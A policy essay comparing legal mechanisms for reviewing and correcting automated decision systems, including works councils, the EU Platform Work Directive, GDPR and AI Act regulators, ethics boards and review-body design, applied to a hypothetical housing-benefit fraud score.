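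By Eurofound's account, this ruling assigns couriers in a remote city to the central operation or the nearest hub for the purposes of representation, so a council there can act for them. The court chose this arrangement because a council needs to negotiate with managers who have authority to decide. But the more local management a company replaces with software, the further away its couriers' representatives will be. Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, quote a German colleague who overstates the ruling by saying that works councils' rights over monitoring technology do not currently apply to app-based businesses.

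German politicians disagree about what to do next. The Federal Council, which represents the states, has asked the government to ensure that platform employees can form a council near where they work and to secure councils' rights over employee data, according to heise online. Covington reports that the governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI, and expects proposals from employers' associations and unions. The coalition also says it will respect co-determination, but some of the rights described here could change.

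### The EU Platform Work Directive

Many couriers have no employment contract and therefore no works council. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. It helps them claim employee status and regulates the software that manages them. As a directive, it takes full effect only once each member state has written it into national law.

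Its rules on data are the most direct. Under Article 7, a platform may not use automated monitoring or decision systems to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to collect data about them while they are neither working nor offering to work. The imaginary delivery company would have to stop recording couriers after they log off, even if nobody had complained.

Articles 9, 10 and 13 give workers' representatives their influence. Article 9 entitles them to written information before a platform introduces a system or makes changes that affect working conditions. The platform has to tell them what kinds of decision the system makes or supports, which main parameters it uses and how much weight each carries. If speed counts for more than customers' ratings, for example, the platform has to tell them.

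Article 13 of the EU Platform Work Directive requires a platform to consult workers' representatives before decisions likely to introduce an automated decision system or substantially change its use. The representatives can bring in an expert where they need one, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country pays a proportionate fee for the expert. Consultation in EU employment law means dialogue and an exchange of views. Representatives can argue, for example, that the system should give less weight to speed, but the directive does not let them stop the company if it disagrees. Germany's stronger co-determination rights remain in force where they apply, because the directive sets a minimum and does not justify weakening existing protection.

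Article 10 of the directive requires the platform to evaluate, at least every two years, how automated decisions affect individual workers, including whether the system treats them equally. The platform must involve workers' representatives, but the directive does not give them a vote on the findings. If the evaluation or the platform's routine oversight reveals a high risk of discrimination, or shows that decisions have infringed someone's rights, the platform must take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in future, including, "if appropriate", modifying the system or ceasing to use it.

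The platform must make that change. It also runs the evaluation that may trigger this duty, so it has an interest in finding nothing wrong. Representatives cannot issue an order themselves, but if they distrust the result, they can bring or support proceedings under national law, where the court or authority can order the platform to hand over relevant evidence.

Under Article 11, one worker's complaint can also lead to a change in a system. Workers can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and request a review, and the platform must reply to that request within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. It must also take the steps necessary to prevent a repeat, including changing the system if appropriate. A successful complaint about one courier's suspension could therefore change how the app treats everyone.

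Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 on data protection matters and can impose fines up to the GDPR's upper limit. Other national authorities and courts enforce the rest, including the duty to consult, and each state sets the penalties. This division may cause trouble because one complaint could involve more than one authority, and the directive only requires them to cooperate. An example is a complaint that a platform left representatives out of an evaluation, misused location data and failed to consult anyone.

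The European Union's directive gives weaker representation to people who are genuinely self-employed. Where national law provides for them to have representatives, those representatives can receive information about the systems and the results of the evaluation, but only to protect personal data. The directive gives them no right to take part in the evaluation or to be consulted about a new system. If a platform successfully defends its couriers' self-employed status, the couriers therefore also have less collective say over its software.

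When Estonia drafted its law, the delivery company Wolt lobbied to narrow the duty to modify. It argued that a platform should have to change or abandon a system only after exhausting other measures, according to ERR News' *Wolt wants parts of new platform work legislation dropped*. Wolt's point about proportion was reasonable, because one mistaken suspension may be weak evidence of a fault in a system that makes thousands of decisions a day, but the words "if appropriate" already allow for that. Requiring platforms to exhaust other measures first would let them go on compensating individuals while the fault remained.

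Estonia passed its Platform Work Act by 51 votes to 22. ERR News' *Platform Work Act passes, boosting rights for Bolt, Wolt drivers and couriers* reports that the country adopted only the directive's minimum requirements after lobbying by Bolt and Wolt, although unions had asked for broader collective protection.

Only four EU states met the directive's deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (EUobserver, 2026). 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) gives the report's four countries as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. A few days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) had counted three, without Lithuania, whose changes take effect in January according to the headline of 15min's *Nuo sausio*. Eight states, including Germany,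 had not published a draft. According to 444, Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans.

For couriers elsewhere, the rights in Articles 9 to 13 depend largely on what national law already provides. The European Commission can open infringement proceedings against governments that miss the deadline, and the EU's Court of Justice can eventually fine them. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the directive, as employers' groups have requested. Laws passed late may also weaken existing protections. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) quotes Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute, who sees a serious risk that Czechia will use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to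 cut protections in other parts of its labour law.

### Regulators that can order corrections

Every EU country has at least one data protection authority, an independent regulator that can investigate in response to a complaint or on its own initiative. Article 58(2) of the GDPR lists its corrective powers, the mildest of which are warnings and reprimands. The authority can also order an organisation to bring its use of personal data into line with the law, restrict or ban that use, and require it to erase data. An order to comply can specify how and by when the organisation must do so, which makes it similar to a revision order.

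If the delivery company kept tracking couriers who had logged off, the authority could order it to stop by 31 March and delete the data it had collected. The company could challenge the order in court. If it disobeyed, it would risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National law can exempt public bodies from these fines, so a housing agency might face less financial pressure to comply, but the order would still bind it.

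Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to dismiss drivers, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). A fine that large gives any platform a strong reason to change, but a fine alone leaves the company to work out how, while an order can name the practice that has to end.

The main limit on a data protection authority is that it enforces the law and does not choose between lawful options. If the housing agency could lawfully cap wrongly flagged claimants at either 5 percent or 8 percent, the authority would have no ground for ordering the lower cap, however many claimants preferred it. It can object to an objective if the agency is using personal data for an unlawful purpose, but not merely because predicting recovered money seems a worse policy than predicting errors in general.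 A works council has more freedom within its own field and can demand a stricter limit simply because its members want one.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives corrective powers to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products on sale meet EU rules. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act must order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline. If the company does not take adequate action, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. Many of the Act's duties fall on the provider that developed the system, so the housing agency's vendor, rather than the agency, could have to fix a faulty score.

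Article 82 of the EU AI Act goes further than the GDPR by letting an authority act without showing a breach. If a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or another public interest that the law protects, the authority can require measures to remove the danger. This could apply to a score that passes every required test but still leads investigators to pursue honest seasonal workers, provided the authority accepted that the workers' fundamental rights were at risk. Officials would make that judgement, and the Act gives claimants and their representatives no vote.

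Authorities can use little of this power yet. The Act classes many systems for managing workers, assessing benefit claims and judging creditworthiness as high-risk, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed the duties that come with that label. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Until those duties apply, an authority can still act against practices that the Act bans outright, such as inferring employees' emotions at work for most purposes, but it cannot hold an ordinary courier score to the high-risk requirements.

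### Research ethics boards

American research institutions have worked under a stronger form of prior approval for decades. Under the federal regulation 45 CFR 46.109, an institutional review board (a committee that protects research participants) can approve a study, require changes to it or reject it. Researchers covered by the rule, mainly those with federal funding, may not begin a study without approval. If the board rejects a study, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond in person or in writing.

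A research ethics board keeps its power over a study after the study starts. The board reviews riskier studies at least once a year, and it can suspend or end its approval if researchers ignore its requirements or participants suffer unexpected serious harm. A federal agency can cut off funding to an institution that seriously fails to comply. The institution's own managers can stop a study that the board has approved, but they cannot authorise one that it has rejected. A review body for automated systems could adopt the same rule, which would let operators be more cautious than the reviewers but not less cautious.

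These boards can require changes to a study's objectives, constraints and data practices, because all three are part of its design. Few other bodies have such broad authority over a single project. For example, a board could tell researchers testing a system that scores couriers to measure injuries as well as speed, limit how many shifts a participant can lose, and delete the location data afterwards.

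But the project has to be research. A university team would normally need a board's approval to give some social workers a risk score and withhold it from others, but an agency that introduced the same score for every family would not, even though many more people would be affected. Federal rules also exempt some government-backed studies of public benefit programmes. Under those rules, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. A board could therefore protect the people in a pilot of the housing score but have no say over the score's use on everyone else after the pilot succeeded.

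### Effective challenge in banks

Banks had to think early about who may challenge a model, because a bad one can lose them a lot of money. In 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It called on banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get appropriate changes made.

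The guidance made this depend on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers need some independence from the team that built the model, and their pay should not suffer when they find fault with it. They have to understand the model well enough to question it. They also need enough authority and support from senior management for others to act on what they find. For example, a bank's validation team might rerun a lending model on fresh data and find that it underestimates defaults among new customers. The team could then restrict the model to existing customers until the developers have fixed it. The guidance envisaged control staff with the authority to impose such restrictions.

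All of this happens within the bank that operates the system. If the head of lending resists, senior managers or the board of directors decide. Bank examiners can criticise weak controls, but supervisory guidance does not have the force of a statute. The reviewers also focus mainly on risks to the bank itself. They might reject a credit score that predicts defaults badly but accept one that predicts them well and leads the bank to reject many reliable borrowers, because losing those borrowers costs the bank comparatively little.

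The same weakness would affect an internal team at the housing agency. The team would know the data and could test changes quickly, but its members would be asking their own employer to give up recovered money to benefit people outside it. Effective challenge is better suited to giving a review body good evidence than to replacing it.

### Canada's peer review without an order

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets requirements for federal departments but leaves each department in control of its own systems. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees how departments are run, issued the directive in 2019. Before launching a system, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels according to its likely effects. For systems at level two or above, the department must also get a peer review from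 qualified experts, who may come from universities, other parts of government or outside companies, and publish at least a plain-language summary of their findings.

If a Canadian department built the housing score, an expert could report that it wrongly flags seasonal workers twice as often as other claimants. The department would have to publish a summary, but the expert could not make it fix the score or delay the launch. The directive requires more senior approval as the level rises, and the Treasury Board must approve systems at the fourth level. Ministers can therefore veto the most consequential systems, but they belong to the same government as the department, and no outside body can order a change to a system that is already running.

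Under this arrangement, a department can obtain a review without first settling who appoints the reviewers, what they may order and how to appeal, which is often not possible with a binding body. Publication also gives journalists and members of parliament something to cite. But the effect depends on whether they take an interest and whether the department minds embarrassment. The summary may not interest anyone if it does not explain how a false flag affects the person flagged.

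### Which parts of a system each law reaches

A system's objective is the hardest part for an outside body to change, because a regulator usually has to find a breach or a serious danger, and a badly chosen objective can still be lawful. Bodies that can judge the choice of objective do so only for a limited group, either the employees of one company or the participants in one study. None of the bodies compared here can require the housing agency, on behalf of its claimants, to predict something other than recovered money.

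A city that wanted to fill that gap could borrow from several of these laws. The German rule that a measure without consent has no effect on employees would deter an agency from launching first and negotiating later. A neutral chair could break deadlocks. The city could also adopt the rule from ethics boards that managers may stop something the reviewers approved but may not overrule the reviewers when they stop it. Data protection law punishes defying an order with a fine, but a public agency would probably require a different sanction, such as a court order to suspend the score.

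| Legal form | Objectives | Constraints | Data practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| German works council and conciliation committee | In part: the criteria for assessing or selecting employees | Yes, for limits on monitoring employees | In part: how the employer may use monitoring data, but no compulsory data protection terms |
| Platform Work Directive | Representatives can comment; the platform must make changes if it finds a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of rights | Some are set by law, such as human decisions on suspensions; representatives can comment on others | Yes, through bans that authorities enforce |
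| Data protection authority under the GDPR | Only where the purpose is unlawful | Only where the law requires a limit | Yes, where it finds a breach |
| Market surveillance authority under the AI Act | Only where the objective causes a breach or a serious danger; mostly from December 2027 | Yes, on the same grounds and dates | Yes, on the same grounds and dates |
| US research ethics board | Yes, within a study | Yes, within a study | Yes, within a study |
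| Effective challenge in a bank | Reviewers can object; management decides | Yes, if management gives reviewers power to restrict a model's use | Reviewers can object; management decides |
| Canada's directive | Peer reviewers can only advise | Peer reviewers can only advise | Peer reviewers can only advise |

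## Choosing members, setting triggers and securing the right to evidence

A city writing its own law for the housing score has to decide early who will sit on the review body. A member who has lived on housing benefit will notice different problems from one who builds statistical models, and each will need different help with the evidence.

### Who sits on the body

Belgium's German-speaking community has given citizens chosen by lot a permanent role in its politics since 2019. A council of 24 people, who serve for 18 months, picks the subjects. For each subject, a new assembly of up to 50 residents drawn by lot makes recommendations that the regional parliament must debate. Members chosen by lot owe their seats to nobody and roughly resemble the public. But they start with little knowledge of the subject, and a plain lottery can miss the people most affected. If one resident in twenty claims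 housing benefit, a panel of 15 has a 46 percent chance of including no claimants (0.95 to the power of 15).

Parity gives the operator and the people affected equal numbers of seats. A German conciliation committee works this way, with a neutral chair to break ties. Both sides know the workplace, and the employer would find it hard to dismiss a decision that its own appointees helped to write. But members tend to vote with whoever appointed them, which often leaves the decision to the chair. Parity also requires an organisation that can appoint members for the affected side. Works councils can do this for employees, but many claimants belong to no organisation, and charities that could speak for them may depend on city grants.

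Elections give members the clearest standing, because employees who dislike what their works council agrees to can replace it. Elections suit people who share a workplace for years. They work less well for housing-benefit claimants, who come and go, and the agency holds the only list of them. A turnout of 3 percent, for example, would give the winners little authority.

Experts find technical faults fastest. The peer reviewers in Canada's federal system, for example, could spot a badly chosen test set that a citizens' panel might miss. But their training does not qualify them to decide how many honest households an agency may investigate for each fraud it finds, and specialists in a small field may hope for work from the agencies and vendors they review.

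Many bodies mix these methods, including the committees behind American kidney allocation, where patients sit alongside transplant doctors. The proportions matter. In 2021 Washington State's legislature set up a workgroup on automated decisions, with at least five members from groups that represent communities at risk of algorithmic bias, at least two researchers and a representative from each of four agencies. The law did not limit the number of agency members. The Office of the Chief Information Officer's *Automated Decision-Making Systems Workgroup Report* (2021) lists 28 members, of whom seven represented advocacy groups, two were researchers and 19 worked for state agencies.

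For the housing score, a body of 15 could have six recent claimants and six other residents, all drawn by lot, and three caseworkers elected by their colleagues. Claimants could not outvote everyone else, which is fair because the body would also decide how much public money the city loses. The agency's managers, its vendor and outside experts would attend and answer questions but not vote.

### The West Midlands data ethics committee

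West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, has an in-house data lab that builds tools such as a forecast of who will reoffend. A committee has advised on the lab's projects since 2019. Its original remit, set out in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019), was to give independent advice to the chief constable and the commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force.

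*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes how a police ethics committee works. Academics in law, computer science and ethics sit on it with lay members and representatives of the police and the commissioner. The committee meets in private every three months, but the commissioner publishes most of its papers. It sees some projects as early ideas and others as finished tools, and a tracker records its questions and recommendations. The chief constable or the commissioner decides whether a project goes ahead. The commissioner appointed the chair and supplies the secretariat, and the committee has "no independent existence, budget or powers".

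The committee's best-known intervention concerned Most Serious Violence, a tool meant to predict who would commit a first offence with a gun or knife. A national police project based in the West Midlands developed it with Home Office money. Wired reported in August 2020 that the developers had found a coding error in the training data. By their figures, the tool's accuracy had been as high as 75 percent, but it fell below 20 percent when they corrected the error. The committee unanimously rejected a proposal to continue, and the police stopped developing the tool in that form. They might have dropped such an inaccurate tool even without the committee's advice. The committee's clearer achievement was that its published papers let outsiders learn about the error.

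Because the West Midlands committee had no budget of its own, it had to ask for outside legal advice instead of hiring a lawyer itself. In the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Responses and Advice* (2020), a member reviewing a project on modern slavery asks for outside lawyers to reassess the legal advice, which seemed to come from inside the police. The response confirms that the forces' joint legal department wrote it, and adds that there was no known precedent for going elsewhere and no clear benefit.

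Access to senior officers was also uncertain. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024) records that, five years after the committee began, the chair was still asking whether a senior police representative would attend future meetings. Those present agreed to suggest that the force send one.

Marion Oswald and colleagues interviewed 26 people about the West Midlands Police data ethics committee and concluded that such a committee can make police AI more valid and responsible. Their conditions include a clear function, visible backing from the chief constable, genuine community representation and officers who explain how they will use a tool's output. Northumbria University, where Oswald works, says the study found that the committee supported operational policing and did not impede it. The study is a good source on how the committee works,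 but it is weaker evidence of the committee's effectiveness because Oswald has chaired it from the start and the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner lists her co-author Claire Paterson-Young as a member.

By 2024–25 the West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel was reviewing the force's projects, including uses of large language models. The British government has since announced that it will abolish police and crime commissioners in 2028. The panel has no legal existence of its own, so it will then depend on whoever takes over the commissioners' work.

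### Safeguards to write into the law

The housing body's founding law can prevent most of these weaknesses. The city council, not the agency, should organise the lottery and confirm the members. A single three-year term means nobody needs the agency's goodwill to keep a seat, and replacing a third of the members each year lets experienced members teach new ones.

Members need to be paid, because otherwise people who lose wages by attending will drop out. The law must also exclude this pay from the income of members who claim benefits, or the agency would deduct it from their benefit.

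The body should hire its own secretary, analyst and lawyer. Washington's legislature gave its workgroup $12,000, which would not buy many days of an independent statistician's time. A budget set as a fixed share of what the agency spends on the system would grow with the work, and the agency could not cut it after an unwelcome decision. Since 2021, German law has treated an expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess AI, although the council must still agree terms with the employer. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives workers' representatives a comparable right to expert help.

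Conflict-of-interest rules should exclude anyone who works for the vendor or is bidding for the agency's contracts. Being a claimant is not a conflict, since claimants are included for their experience, but a member should withdraw if an example under discussion comes from her own file.

Members whose rent depends on the operator face a serious risk of retaliation. A German employer may not reduce works council members' pay for time spent on council business, and can dismiss them only for serious cause and with the consent of the council or a court. Caseworkers on the housing body need similar protection. If a member is a claimant, someone outside the agency should check any decision to investigate her or cut her benefit, both while she serves and for a year after she leaves.

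### What opens a review

A body with binding power should not need an invitation to begin a review. The law can name several events that trigger one, each covering cases the others miss.

| Trigger | In the housing case | What it misses on its own |
|---|---|---|
| First use | The agency cannot score real claims until the body has reviewed the plan | Faults that appear only in use |
| Substantial change | A new version flags noticeably different people | Harm from a system that nobody has altered |
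| Fixed interval | A review at least every two years | Anything urgent |
| Incident | Ten successful appeals on the same ground within six months | Harm to people who never appeal |
| Petition | A request from 100 claimants or a recognised advice charity | Patterns that no claimant can see from one case |

In German-speaking Belgium, 100 signatures are enough to propose a subject, but the citizens' council still chooses among the proposals. The housing body should likewise be free to choose which petitions to review. The other four triggers should require a review, because the agency could press the body not to conduct one if it had a choice.

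### Defining a substantial change

The EU's AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after launch that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. This definition suits product safety, since a provider should not have to certify a machine again after every planned update, but it is too narrow for a review body. Monthly retraining could change who gets investigated, yet it would not count as a substantial modification if the vendor had listed it in its original plan.

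Such definitions can determine whether legal duties apply to a system. Under an amendment that the European Union adopted in July 2026, a high-risk system already in use when the main duties begin will be exempt from them until someone significantly changes its design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Until then, an agency with an old scoring system has a reason to describe every change as minor.

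The housing law could instead define change by its effect on people. Suppose the agency keeps a test set of 10,000 past claims and runs the old and new versions of the score on it. The old version flags 1,000 claims.

- If the agency lowers the threshold and flags 1,400, then 400 claims get a different result. That is 4 percent of the total, although nobody has touched the model.
- If it retrains the model, the new version may flag 1,000 claims again, but with 300 new ones in place of 300 old ones. The number of flags is the same, yet 600 claims, or 6 percent, get a different result.

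A rule that opens a review when more than 2 percent of results change would catch both, but it also needs a limit for each group. If a test set of 10,000 cases includes 500 seasonal workers and an update newly flags 100 of them, only 1 percent of all results have changed, but a fifth of the seasonal workers now face an investigation.

The agency should compare each new version of the system with the last version the body reviewed. If it compared each version only with the previous one, four updates that each changed 1.5 percent of results could add up to a 6 percent change without triggering a review.

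Some changes should count whatever the test shows: a new objective, a new source of personal data, a new use for the score (such as suspending payments), its extension to other people, or the removal of a human check. Old claims resemble new ones less over time, so the agency should add recent claims to the test and run both versions on them. Retraining a model on identical data can change some results by chance, so the body should measure that variation before it settles on 2 percent or any other figure.

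### Keeping the docket manageable

Washington's workgroup held ten two-hour meetings and, alongside its other work, examined only one system, a risk assessment that affects about 27,000 people in prison or under supervision. A part-time housing body could perhaps complete three or four full reviews a year.

A loose definition of what counts as a system makes the problem worse. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019), which advised the mayor on agencies' use of algorithms, worked under a law whose definition arguably covered a spreadsheet with a sum in it. Its members discussed alternatives for months and never agreed on one. Washington's law covers algorithms that cause the government to treat one resident differently from another, a definition that is still broad but focuses on consequences.

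New York's task force proposed ranking automated decision systems by the size and permanence of their effects, their use of personal information and how easy they are to explain. These are sensible criteria for deciding which systems to review first, but the task force would have let agencies identify their own highest-priority systems. An agency that wants to avoid scrutiny will rank its systems low, so the review body's staff should set the rankings or at least check a sample of the agencies' rankings.

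Staff can also combine petitions that raise the same complaint and give small changes a short written review, though any three members can demand a full one. If the queue is still too long, a new system or version should stay out of use until the body reviews it, so that the delay affects the agency and gives it a reason to support a bigger budget for the body. The body should review incidents first because people are already being harmed. The agency should be able to withdraw a faulty version at any time without asking the body.

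### New York's task force asks what the city uses

In August 2017 James Vacca, a New York City council member, introduced a bill that would have made agencies publish the source code of systems they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. City officials warned of security risks and of people gaming the systems. A later draft would have required the mayor to publish a list of systems and their purposes. The final version dropped all the disclosure requirements and only created a task force (Richardson 2019, *Confronting Black Boxes*). The council passed it 47–0, and it became Local Law 49 in January 2018 without the mayor's signature.

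The law gave the task force 18 months to recommend:

1. which systems should be subject to new rules;
2. how people could obtain an explanation of a decision;
3. how to find out whether a system disproportionately affects a protected group;
4. what to do for people harmed by such a system;
5. what to publish so that the public could assess each system;
6. whether agencies could archive systems and their data.

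The recommendations were not binding. The law also did not require any disclosure that would reveal proprietary information, interfere with policing, endanger public safety or break other laws. The mayor or the chair could keep members out of meetings where such information might come up.

Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed the members, who were unpaid. They included academics and civil rights advocates, but also officials from the police, education and social services departments, whose systems were under discussion. All three chairs were city officials.

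Outside members repeatedly asked which systems the city was using. At a council hearing in April 2019, almost a year after their appointment, the chairs said that the city did not plan to give the task force or the public a list. They admitted that the members had not yet examined any city system and had not agreed on a definition of one. One outside member testified that the task force needed this information to fulfil its mandate and asked the council to help get it. Albert Fox Cahn, who took part in some meetings, later wrote of delays followed by "outright denials", according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn*. A city spokesman replied that Cahn had attended only three of several dozen meetings and events and had misunderstood the task force's legal mandate.

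Cahn's attendance has little to do with whether the city supplied a list, and the official report supports the main complaint. It says that some members strongly believed they needed to review systems in use, while others worried about privacy, security and trade secrets. The task force eventually agreed on a legal review procedure and saw four examples, from the transport, police, education and fire departments. The city's legal point is stronger, since the council had removed the duty to publish a list from the bill, but that did not prevent the city from showing the list to its own advisers in confidence.

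The task force published its report in November 2019. It had collected more than 400 recommendations but adopted only those its members could agree on, so many of the adopted ones were general. The report proposed a central office to write guidelines, advise agencies and review what they reported. It left out enforcement powers for the office because members disagreed about them. De Blasio responded with an executive order creating an algorithms management and policy officer inside his own Office of Operations.

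Richardson's shadow report followed in December. It is a participant's account, because she edited it at the AI Now Institute, a research centre whose co-founder Meredith Whittaker had sat on the task force, and several contributors had campaigned for more disclosure. It does not assess the official recommendations, and is most useful for its detailed record of the process and its proposals for other governments. In the Nextgov article, Richardson also argued that the city should buy only from firms willing to disclose how their technology works.

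A week after the official report came out, council member Peter Koo introduced a bill requiring the city to report annually on the systems its agencies use, and a version of it became law in 2022. The city could evidently compile a list once the law required one. Washington's legislature avoided the problem by naming three systems and telling its workgroup to choose one, so the corrections department could not plausibly claim to be unsure which system members were asking about. The American Civil Liberties Union drafted written questions, the department answered them, and members then sent further questions.

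### Cross-check and the questions a body knows to ask

A review body can also receive answers to its questions and still miss important facts. Meta's cross-check programme gave posts by selected users, including politicians, celebrities and business partners, extra review before the company removed them. In 2021 Facebook, as Meta was then called, asked its Oversight Board to rule on Donald Trump's suspension and to advise on how to treat political leaders' accounts, but did not mention cross-check. The board learned of the programme only because it asked whether Trump's accounts had gone through the ordinary process. Facebook declined to answer seven of the board's 46 questions in the case and answered two others only in part.

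The board then recommended that Facebook publish error rates for cross-check decisions alongside those for ordinary ones. Facebook replied that this was not feasible and that cross-check applied to "a small number of decisions". In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal, using documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen, reported that the programme had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The next month the board said that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming". Facebook conceded that its description of cross-check's scale could mislead, asked the board for an opinion on the programme and agreed to share documents.

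That opinion, published in December 2022, found that cross-check seemed designed more to serve business interests than to protect human rights. It made 32 recommendations, and Meta accepted 26 of them in full or in part. The board secured these commitments only after an employee had copied internal documents and a newspaper had published them.

The board did not know what to ask, so a right to have its questions answered would not have been enough. An operator should also have a duty to volunteer anything that could affect the decision, including special treatment for particular groups. The operator of the housing score, for example, would have to disclose a manager's private list of addresses that investigators skip.

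### Powers to obtain evidence

The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act contain a recent model. They give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole charge of certain systems, mainly those built by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The housing score would fall outside its remit, but a city could copy much of the list of powers. The office can:

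- order a company to give access to a system and explain it;
- enter business premises, examine records and take copies;
- ask staff for explanations during an inspection and record their answers;
- order a company to keep data and documents;
- appoint independent experts and auditors.

A housing body needs to choose its own tests, though it might not need to enter premises. An agency that picks the test will pick one it expects to pass. The body's analyst should be able to submit made-up claims that differ in only one respect, such as irregular pay, and see whether the score changes. Staff should be able to answer questions without their managers in the room. The duty to keep records should begin as soon as a trigger occurs, before anyone has time to alter the files.

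Vendors will object that their models are trade secrets, which is partly reasonable, since a competitor could profit from the code. The body's analyst can inspect that material under a confidentiality agreement and report the findings to members. If the vendor still objects, a judge can examine the material and decide, much as the EU's top court required in a 2025 ruling on explanations of credit scores. The number of honest claimants flagged is a fact about the agency's conduct, and no vendor should be able to keep it secret. The city should settle these terms in the purchasing contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. Under the amended AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers will similarly have to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply (Council of the European Union, 2026).

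Personal data needs different precautions. Most questions about the score can be answered with totals alone, and members can read case files with names and addresses removed. Testing for discrimination is harder, because the agency may hold no data on ethnicity or may believe it cannot use the data it has. A new Article 4a of the AI Act allows organisations to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough, provided they keep it under strict security and delete it afterwards. The article permits but does not require users of high-risk systems, such as the agency, to do this, so the housing law would have to let the review body order the test.

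### Article 77 of the AI Act

European authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, have a right to evidence of their own under Article 77 of the AI Act. The July 2026 amendment rewrote its first paragraph and added two more. Suppose an equality body suspects that the housing score discriminates against migrants. It would now proceed as follows:

1. It asks the market surveillance authority, the national regulator under the Act, for information or documents that someone has created or kept under the Act. It must need them to do its job, and it must stay within its jurisdiction.
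2. The regulator has to grant access. If necessary it must obtain the material from the vendor or the agency, without undue delay.
3. The equality body receives the material electronically, in accessible language and a machine-readable format.
4. If the documents do not show whether anyone has broken the law, the equality body can ask the regulator, with reasons, to organise a technical test. The regulator must involve it closely. This part of the article predates the amendment, which left it alone.

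Under the new wording, requests for documents go through the regulator, which the original did not require. This helps an equality body with no technical staff, since the regulator knows what documents should exist and can demand them. It also makes the equality body dependent on how quickly the regulator acts, and "without undue delay" is not a deadline. Mondaq reports that when the Commission first proposed the change, the EU's data protection bodies supported closer cooperation but wanted clearer roles. Under the final text, each authority keeps its existing powers, so a data protection authority can still go directly to the agency under the GDPR.

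The housing body could not use Article 77 itself, because a group of claimants, residents and caseworkers does not enforce EU law. The housing body could ask an equality body to request the documentation, but confidentiality rules might stop the equality body from sharing what it received. There may also be little to request for some time, because the duty to document high-risk benefit systems begins only in December 2027, and in 2030 for many older public systems.

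### If the operator withholds evidence

The AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day that the company defies a binding request for information. It can also fine a company for misleading answers and reopen a settled case if the settlement rested on incomplete information. Daily penalties suit companies better than public agencies, because a fine on a city agency mostly moves public money between accounts and may leave less for claimants.

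If the agency withholds evidence, the law could let the body presume that the evidence would count against it. For example, if managers will not say how often the score wrongly flags seasonal workers, the body could proceed as if the rate exceeded the cap, and the agency could rebut this at any time by producing the figures. The presumption should apply only to evidence that the agency has or could reasonably obtain. Otherwise, the body might order a change based on a number that nobody could have known.

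The agency should not use a new version of the score until the body has received the evidence. If a version is already in use, the body could ask a court to suspend it when the evidence has not arrived within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. The body should first ask how the agency would choose its investigations during the suspension, because the alternative may also be biased, as Amsterdam found when it returned to caseworkers.

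## Records to keep at each stage of an automated decision

An agency has to create records as it works, because a right to obtain evidence achieves little if the agency never recorded it. Two years after launch, nobody can reliably reconstruct why managers chose to have the system predict recovered money, or what a caseworker saw on her screen on a particular day.

### From commissioning to investigation

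Cobbe and colleagues call a process reviewable if an organisation keeps records that let outsiders examine both individual decisions and the process as a whole. They divide the process into four stages: commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. The table applies these stages to the housing score.

| Stage and step | Record | Who writes it | Question it helps a reviewer answer |
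|---|---|---|---|
| **Commissioning:** defining the problem | Note on the chosen objective and the rejected ones | Senior managers | Why does the score predict recovered money? |
| Assessing the impact | Assessment of possible harm, with outside comments | Policy and legal staff | Did anyone foresee trouble for seasonal workers? |
| Buying the system | Specification, contract and the vendor's answers | Purchasing staff | Who can change the model, and who must supply test results? |
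| **Model building:** collecting data | Datasheet | Data team | Whose past claims did the model learn from? |
| Preparing data | List of exclusions, corrections and labels | Data team and vendor | What counted as an overpayment? |
| Training | Model version, settings and variables | Vendor | How does irregular pay affect the score? |
| Testing | Results for each group, including failed tests | Vendor and agency analysts | Did the agency know about the false flags before launch? |
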